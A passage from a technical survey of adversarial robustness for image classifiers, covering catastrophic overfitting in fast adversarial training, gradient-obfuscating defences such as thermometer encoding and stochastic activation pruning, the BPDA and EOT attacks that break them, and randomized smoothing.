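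They drew each pixel's starting value at random from the whole permitted range, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had randomly moved every pixel up or down by the same fixed amount. With standard techniques for faster training, they reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one graphics card. PGD training with the same techniques took 17 minutes to reach that accuracy, although longer PGD training reached 50.69%.

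Even with the random start, robust accuracy was again zero when the step size was 16/255. Wong and colleagues noticed that in failed runs the model had been robust for a while and then suddenly lost its robustness. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a researcher who monitored only FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement.

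They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. Alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear within the budget, and FGSM then finds the worst perturbation. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they make the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every pixel by the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with normal PGD training, so this kind of variety was unnecessary. They argued instead that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain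 FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%.

This also explains why the random start stops working at larger budgets. At 10/255, networks trained with it had 0% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

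### Why training does not correct itself

Several explanations build on label leaking. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the perturbation comes to carry the label and then dominates the prediction. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the perturbation to a weak backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network output a particular label. Label information is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues examined had misleading gradients even though its training attack never used the true label.

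*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the loss more directly, by varying the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, and again at 6/255 in the opposite direction. The one-pixel example has a similar pattern, with a small bump in the loss next to the starting point, a low loss where FGSM lands and a high loss in the opposite direction. *SORA* attributes this pattern to training with a fixed, fairly large step, which lowers the loss only where that step lands. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that training with a fixed ε made networks robust only to that ε, so they drew it at random for each image.

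*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the best account so far of why training does not recover. Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM training and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights over recent training steps. A network with these averaged weights maintained 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the drop.

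Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Because the robust and collapsed networks have almost the same training loss, training does not push the weights back. This adds to the argument of Tramèr and colleagues by showing that a degenerate solution needs only a training loss similar to the robust one's, not a lower one.

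The explanation is incomplete for plain FGSM training. Pan assumes that the weights move randomly, so averaging them cancels most of the movement. Here the weights drift steadily in a harmful direction, and their average eventually moves the same way.

### Turning it into a working defence

Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each pass through the data, and to reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped by more than 8 percentage points. The resets work only if the training loss also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, because this penalty keeps the averaged weights robust. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets had a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

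The timing of the reset can greatly affect final accuracy. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one pass later and led to 7.94%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same small network, a ResNet-18, without extra data. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with Pan's later result in the last row.

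| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| Label information elimination (LIET) | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| Nuclear-norm training (NuAT) | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| Logit penalties with weight resets | 50.45% | 63 minutes |

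Plain FGSM training scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIET, which targets the label information in the perturbations. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

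The robustness of the repaired networks appears to be real. On Pan's networks, the black-box search in AutoAttack found no errors that its gradient attacks had missed, as expected when the gradients are informative.

A defence that works on CIFAR-10 may not work as well on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights. LIET reached 26.64% and Pan's method 27.15%.

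SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, addresses this problem by adjusting the attack's step size during training. It compares the gradient before and after the step, and shortens later steps when the two disagree. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. SORA also draws a different step size for each pixel value, up to the current maximum.

The researchers used the same settings on every dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM training and 1.90% for N-FGSM, a method with larger random starts. SORA's lead over N-FGSM was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM reached 15.52%.

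None of these methods is guaranteed to prevent collapse. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. One of Pan's networks also lost its robustness on the test images while its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the check that triggers the resets would have missed it.

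## Thermometer encoding and image transformations: removing the derivative

Training on FGSM images hid a network's gradients by accident, but other defences removed the derivative on purpose, usually by rounding the image before it reached the network. Athalye and colleagues found several such defences when they studied papers from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They counted thirteen papers on defences, set aside those that offered mathematical proofs or addressed only black-box attackers, and attacked the remaining nine.

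Two of the nine defenses did not obfuscate gradients, and both use adversarial training. One is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other, cascade adversarial training, saves time by running iterative attacks only on a first network and single-step attacks on the second. It kept about 15% accuracy with perturbations limited to 0.015, while PGD training kept more than 70%.

The new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the other seven defences and to 55% for the seventh, Defense-GAN. One of the six was a detector that flags suspicious images by their distance to neighbouring ones. It missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even though the attackers had ignored the detector when making the examples. Two others, thermometer encoding and a set of image transformations, put an operation without a usable derivative in front of the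 network.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value x with a row of l ones and zeros:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel at 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. The network takes these digits as its inputs and trains as usual.

Thermometer encoding was meant to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow, one of its designers, had earlier attributed adversarial examples to nearly linear behaviour. An ordinary first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so its response to that pixel is a straight line. With thermometer encoding, the layer has a separate weight for each digit of the pixel's code, so the response becomes a staircase whose steps can go up or down by any amount.

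The staircase also removes the derivative. Raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the loss stays the same and its derivative is zero. The derivative does not exist at a threshold, where the code jumps. The attacker can still change the code, since adding 8/255 takes a pixel from 0.68 past the threshold at 0.7. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 63% of them lie within 8/255 of a threshold.

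Since PGD could not work on the codes directly, the designers built a discrete attack called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, it keeps a score for every code the budget allows and feeds the network a mixture of those codes, weighted by the softmax of the scores. The mixture varies smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can adjust them by gradient ascent. At the end, each pixel takes the code with the highest score.

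Under LS-PGA, a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding alone was 50% accurate at a perturbation budget of 0.031. When the designers also trained the network on images generated by seven steps of LS-PGA, accuracy rose to 79.16%. The previous best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack was 50.00%.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

BPDA, the attack that broke these defences, is simplest when the defence is a function g that cleans up the image before an ordinary network f classifies it. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the product of the derivatives of g and the gradient of f at the cleaned-up image g(x). The gradient of f is usable, but rounding makes the derivatives of g zero, so the product is also zero.

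But g has to return an image close to the original, or the network could not classify it. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can pretend that g is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image through the real defence and the network, backpropagates to the defence's output, and applies that gradient to the original pixels. Researchers had already used this method, the straight-through estimator, to train networks with on-off units. It also makes the attack work again on the linear model with a rounded score. With the derivative of rounding set to 1, the gradient is again −(1 − p)·w, and FGSM finds the adversarial image in one step.

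A derivative of 1 is right on average, even though it is wrong for nearly every pixel. Suppose a defence rounds pixels to eight levels, which are 1/7 or about 0.143 apart, and the attacker raises 1,000 evenly spread pixel values by 0.005 each. About 35 values cross a rounding boundary, so their rounded values jump by 0.143, and the other rounded values don't change. The total change after rounding is 35 × 0.143 ≈ 5, which matches the attacker's total change of 1,000 × 0.005 = 5.

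The identity cannot stand in for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues therefore generalised the method to any layer without a usable derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function that approximates the layer, runs the real layer on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of the approximation on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding they chose a clipped ramp:

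τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Each ramp stays at zero up to its threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. For a pixel at 0.66, the values are:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

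The paper links the two with τ = floor(τ̂). This must be a misprint, because rounding down would turn all ten digits into zeros. Rounding up (the ceiling function) turns every positive ramp value into 1 and reproduces the code.

The backward pass computes the gradient for this pixel by adding up the loss derivatives for the first six digits. This estimate is crude because it includes the first five digits, which a small change cannot flip, and omits the seventh, which would flip next as the pixel gets brighter. The attack still works because it takes many steps and only needs a gradient that is roughly right most of the time.

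The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. In the table, the code's digits add up to 6 and the ramp's values to 1.86, so the ramp would give the network much smaller inputs than it was trained on. Its activations would differ, and the attacker would be computing the gradient of a different classifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective. The same problem may explain why LS-PGA is weak, since it takes its gradients from mixtures of codes that the real encoder never produces.

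### Training against the weaker attack

BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, so thermometer encoding alone added no measurable robustness.

For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then cut it to 30% with BPDA. PGD training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse. The designers' own black-box test had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than LS-PGA did with full access to the model.

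The cause is that adversarial training teaches a network to resist the perturbations its training attack finds, and LS-PGA missed many of the harmful ones. The network wasn't trained on those, so it didn't learn to resist them. FGSM training fails in a similar way, except that the network itself learns to weaken the attack.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran an experiment that is close to a direct test of whether a stronger training attack would have made the defense work. They rounded pixels to a few levels, as thermometer encoding does, but kept them as ordinary numbers. They then retrained networks on the rounded images and attacked them using BPDA with a smoother stand-in for the rounding, a weighted average of the levels in which nearer levels count more.

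| Network and budget | Levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | No rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| | 2 | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 2/255 | No rounding | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| | 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| | 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | No rounding | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| | 16 | 87.65% | 47.18% |
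| | 2 | 78.35% | 38.32% |

At the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, rounding to sixteen levels raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by less than two percentage points, and rounding to two levels lowered both figures. Rounding helped an ordinary CIFAR-10 network more, but only at a quarter of that budget, and it lowered clean accuracy.

MNIST is different because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, far from the boundary between two levels. In the median image, an attacker can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across that boundary. For many images, Chen and colleagues could prove robustness by listing every rounded image that an attacker could produce and checking its label. With an adversarially trained network and two levels, this worked for 96.43% of test images at a budget of 0.1, but for only 4.31% at 0.3, mostly because there were too many combinations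 to check. CIFAR-10 pixels aren't grouped this way. With a palette of 300 colours, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ rounded versions that an attacker could produce, and an ordinary network is likely to misclassify some of them.

### Five image transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the perturbation from ImageNet photographs before classifying them. They tested five transformations:

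- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and reloads it.
- Total variance minimisation discards each pixel with a probability of one half, then builds a new image that matches the remaining pixels but varies as little as possible between neighbours.
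- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For each patch, it finds the ten most similar ones among a million patches from clean photographs, picks one at random, and hides the seams.

These operations also damage clean images, so the researchers retrained their networks on transformed images. Accuracy on clean images was then between 65% and 70% for cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting, compared with 76% for the same network without a defence.

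Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the transformation. They measured each perturbation by its Euclidean length relative to that of the image. With perturbations of 6%, networks using these three transformations kept between 33% and 44% accuracy under an iterative version of FGSM, while a network trained with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training kept 5%. Under single-step FGSM, however, the ensemble-trained network did better, with 69% accuracy compared with at most 50% for the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the transformation secret favoured their own defences in this comparison.

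They argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. An attacker cannot backpropagate through the selection of a patch from a database. The attacker also cannot know which pixels or patches the defence will pick, and so needs one perturbation that works for all possible outcomes. They called randomness "particularly crucial" and considered it a weakness of adversarial training that its networks are differentiable.

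### Attacking the transformations

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the strongest results on Inception v3, where accuracy was above 60% for perturbations of 1%, and then attacked each transformation separately. They used BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, against bit-depth reduction and JPEG. They used EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws, against cropping, and combined the two methods against total variance minimisation and quilting.

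Accuracy against the strongest defence fell to 0%, and every attack produced the particular wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. A 1% perturbation was the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. It corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.005 per pixel value, little more than one brightness step. (The paper's text has 0.05, but the 0.005 in its summary table is the figure that fits.)

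The attackers in the original tests used gradients from the same kind of network, but computed them on the untransformed image. BPDA computes them on the transformed image, so each step reflects what the transformation has already removed.

Keeping the random draws secret did not help either. An attacker who cannot predict them can still make their own draws in the same way and find a perturbation that works for most of them. Guo and colleagues suggested that the defence might be stronger against someone who does not know the exact quilting process. Athalye and colleagues responded to such arguments by saying that a defender must assume the attacker has read the paper describing the defence.

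Having more possible random draws does not necessarily make the search much harder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a perturbation effective across a moderate number of draws often works on new ones too. It advises researchers to first try the attack with the random numbers fixed. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, because randomness cannot be the cause.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that the cropping defence had too little randomness to require EOT. The EOT attack had averaged 30 gradients at each of 1,000 steps and succeeded on every image. Plain PGD with smaller steps and one gradient per step succeeded on 99.0% with a thirtieth of the computation. The defence draws new crops at each step, so taking many small steps also averages over the crops.

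Retraining on transformed images creates a further difficulty. If a network gave an image the same label whatever the random draw, the transformation would have no effect on clean or on attacked images. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with "images" that are single numbers. The two classes are spread around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to make up for this shift, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 for the noise and a budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

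| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence adds noise and falls as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy. In this example, the defence never raises robust accuracy as a share of all inputs.

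*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports a matching result for real randomised defences, which were no less robust when made deterministic.

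## Random pruning and random resizing: making the gradient noisy

Guo and colleagues wanted their image transformations to be non-differentiable and random. Two other defences from ICLR 2018 rely on randomness alone. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units in the network, while random resizing and padding changes the size and position of the image. An attacker can still compute a gradient, but each gradient comes from a random draw that probably won't recur.

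### Pruning random units

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy usually involves random choices. Their method works on a network that is already trained and leaves its weights alone. In each layer, it gives unit j, whose output (activation) is hⱼ, the probability

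pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It then draws units r times with these probabilities, with replacement, and sets to zero every unit that was never drawn. A unit survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The method divides each surviving activation by qⱼ, so the unit's average output over many random prunings is still hⱼ.

In a layer of 100 units with 100 draws, a unit with an average-sized activation has p = 0.01 and survives 63% of the time. A unit with an activation five times as large survives more than 99% of the time. One with an activation a tenth as large survives about 10% of the time, and when it does, its activation is multiplied by about 10.5. The network prunes every layer afresh on each pass, and the final prediction averages the outputs of several passes.

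Dhillon and colleagues tested the method by running an iterative attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The attack averaged ten gradients at each step when it targeted the pruned network.

| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | Unpruned | 89.8% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Pruned | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Pruned | Unpruned | 83.3% | 50.8% |

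The last row shows a warning sign: an attacker who ignored the pruning did far more damage than one who took it into account. Dhillon and colleagues thought this was because the pruned network's gradients were noisier and took more computation. They had also tried dropout, random noise on the weights and activations, and several other ways of randomising the network. None worked as well as pruning, and they left open why pruning worked better.

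### Resizing and padding the image

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence that randomises the input without changing the network. It enlarges a 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. An image of width w can go in (331 − w + 1)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total. The defence needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. On 5,000 images that the original networks all classified correctly, accuracy with the defence was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

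It also did well against attackers who could not see it. Xie and colleagues added it to a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training. The combination scored 0.924 in a 2017 defence competition and came second among 107 teams. The same network without the random layers scored 0.773 and came 56th.

In their strongest test, the researchers gave the attacker knowledge of the defence and let it optimise against 21 fixed patterns, made from five image sizes with up to five positions each. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might not converge. The results below are for Inception v3 on 500 images. DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, is an iterative attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image.

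| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 attacked patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks succeeded on almost every pattern they were optimised against but failed on most new ones. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns. But an attack that searches for the smallest possible change stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the image can make the attack fail. The attacks could also overfit to the 21 patterns, which never changed.

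### Expectation over Transformation

The method that defeats such defences came from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make an object that a classifier would mislabel from any angle. They treated viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and printing errors as random transformations, and optimised the object's surface pattern to fool the classifier under all of them at once. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times, and labelled it a turtle twice.

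Expectation over Transformation (EOT) replaces the loss for one random draw with the average loss over all of them. If the defence applies transformation tᵢ with probability πᵢ, the attacker wants to raise

J(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇J(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ · ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. An attacker can estimate it by running the defence k times, backpropagating through each run and averaging the gradients.

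This is exact for resizing, where the probabilities are the same for every image. It is only approximate for pruning, because changing a pixel changes the activations, and therefore each unit's chance of surviving. The averaged gradient ignores that effect.

Averaging k draws divides the noise in the estimate by √k. Suppose one pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of s across draws. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of k draws has variance k·s² and their average has variance s²/k. The standard deviation of the average is therefore s/√k, which is 0.32s for k = 10 and 0.10s for k = 100.

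PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so its success depends on how often the sign is right. The table assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution.

| Size of the true derivative | Sign correct, 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5s | 69% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1s | 54% | 62% | 84% |

The error s/√k does not depend on the number of possible patterns, just as the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. An attacker therefore does not need to try all 12,528 patterns. The attacker can draw a few new ones at random at each step, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a fixed set. With ten draws at each of 100 steps, the attack samples 1,000 patterns.

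EOT makes attacks slower. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that averaging 100 gradients for 512 images would take about 0.6 hours on eight graphics cards, and averaging 1,000 would take about six hours. Athalye and colleagues, in their 2018 study of the ICLR defences, did not count this as protection. They wrote that if two defences fail equally often, one is not more robust because it takes ten times as long to attack.

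### Breaking resizing, and breaking pruning twice

EOT lowered the accuracy of Inception v3 with random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0%. The attack used a perturbation budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) used to measure the 32.8%.

Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the adversarial image in all ten of ten runs, because a randomised classifier can get an image wrong once by chance. Under this strict rule, an attack still has a 40% chance of counting as a failure even if the defence classifies the image correctly just 5% of the time.

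The pruning defence divided by numbers close to zero, which made its gradients explode. They fixed this first, then attacked the defence by averaging ten gradients per step. They reported that accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at 0.031 was just under 10%.

Those pruning figures were wrong. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Dhillon, who had worked on the defence, and Carlini, who had worked on the attack, found that the attackers had rebuilt the defence incorrectly. Their version made each prediction from a single pass instead of an average over many. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, they then doubled the number of draws per layer, which weakened the pruning. In the 100-unit layer above, this would make an average-sized unit drop out 13% of the time instead of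 37%.

With the original number of draws and predictions averaged over 100 passes, the EOT attack produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images at 0.031, even after 10,000 steps. The defence kept the accuracy its designers had claimed.

Dhillon and Carlini then looked for other signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on the unpruned network produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the pruned one, so they used BPDA to run the pruned network forwards and take the gradient from the unpruned one. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

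The unpruned gradient works because scaling by 1/qⱼ keeps each activation the same on average. Averaged over many passes, the pruned network behaves much like the original, whose gradient has no noise. Dhillon and colleagues' own experiment had suggested this attack two years earlier, when gradients from the unpruned network did more damage than gradients from the pruned one.

Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both teams had published their code. They also warned against assuming that BPDA always helps, since an incorrect gradient often weakens an attack.

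### Randomized smoothing: noise with a proof

Randomized smoothing also classifies random versions of an image, but it comes with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. It returns the class that f chooses most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value:

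g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In practice they set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets at least 90% of the votes, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

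The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. All the defender knows is that f assigns at least a share p_A of the original cloud to class A. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share for class A is

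Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, so class A still wins. At a length of 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

This argument does not assume a particular attack or depend on the gradient of f. No perturbation shorter than R changes the answer, even if the attacker has perfect gradients, unlimited computing time or a lucky guess. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *RRISE* that the guarantee holds for any perturbation "no matter its source". The only evidence for pruning and resizing was that particular attacks had failed, so their measured accuracy was an upper bound on their true accuracy under attack, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

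Smoothing also uses noise for a different purpose. Pruning and resizing used randomness to confuse the attacker, but g is a fixed function, and smoothing needs random samples only because nobody can compute the vote shares exactly. The samples must still be fresh for each query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes the usual white-box assumption that the attacker cannot know what noise the defender will draw.

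The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 photographs at that rate takes more than 1,500 hours. Predicting a label without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

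It also costs accuracy, because the network has to recognise very noisy images. The table shows the best ImageNet results for several radii.

| Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small compared with the budgets used elsewhere in the literature. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph by 4/255 moves it about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

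Recent work has focused on making randomized smoothing faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and certifies images almost ten times faster. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares in a single pass, and lose at most 0.84 percentage points of certified accuracy. However, they calibrate that network on ordinary images and assume that later inputs come from the same distribution, and attacked images do not.

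Zargarbashi and colleagues do allow for attacked inputs. Their test approves or rejects each prediction after one run of the network, instead of the 1,950 they use for a standard certificate. In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average. Over many future images, the test should wrongly approve at most a set share (5% in their main ImageNet experiment), but nothing is guaranteed for any single image. At a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the standard certificate.

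### DRIFT: filters with conflicting gradients

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) returned to randomness without a proof and tried to make EOT fail. They argue that EOT succeeds because the gradients from different random draws largely agree, so averaging them brings out a common direction. Their defence puts four small filters in front of a trained ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each pass. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image. Training rewards the filters for keeping the right label and for resisting attacks made on the classifier alone, and penalises them when their gradients point the same way.

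The supporting theorem covers perturbations made on one filter and used against another, and the experiments agree with it. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, accuracy under such transferred attacks was between 71% and 77%. An EOT attacker, however, works on all the filters together, and differences between their gradients slow this attack without stopping it. If the four gradients were equally long and exactly perpendicular, a step along their average would still raise the loss for every filter, at half the rate of an equally long step along that filter's own gradient.

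Guesmi and Shafique report 80.5% accuracy for ViT-B/16 on clean images. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy falls to 56.7% under PGD with EOT and 54.9% under AutoAttack with EOT. Adding BPDA, which treated the filters as the identity when computing gradients, made the attack weaker and left accuracy at 64.2%. This is unsurprising, since the filters are differentiable and the identity discards their real derivatives.

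The PGD attack averaged only five draws per step. An experiment in the appendix used more:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255 and above, accuracy was still falling by about six points between ten draws and twenty, so even the last column probably overstates the defence. With four equally likely filters, five draws miss at least one filter in 77% of steps. Computing one gradient for each filter would give the exact average in four passes, one fewer than the main test used.

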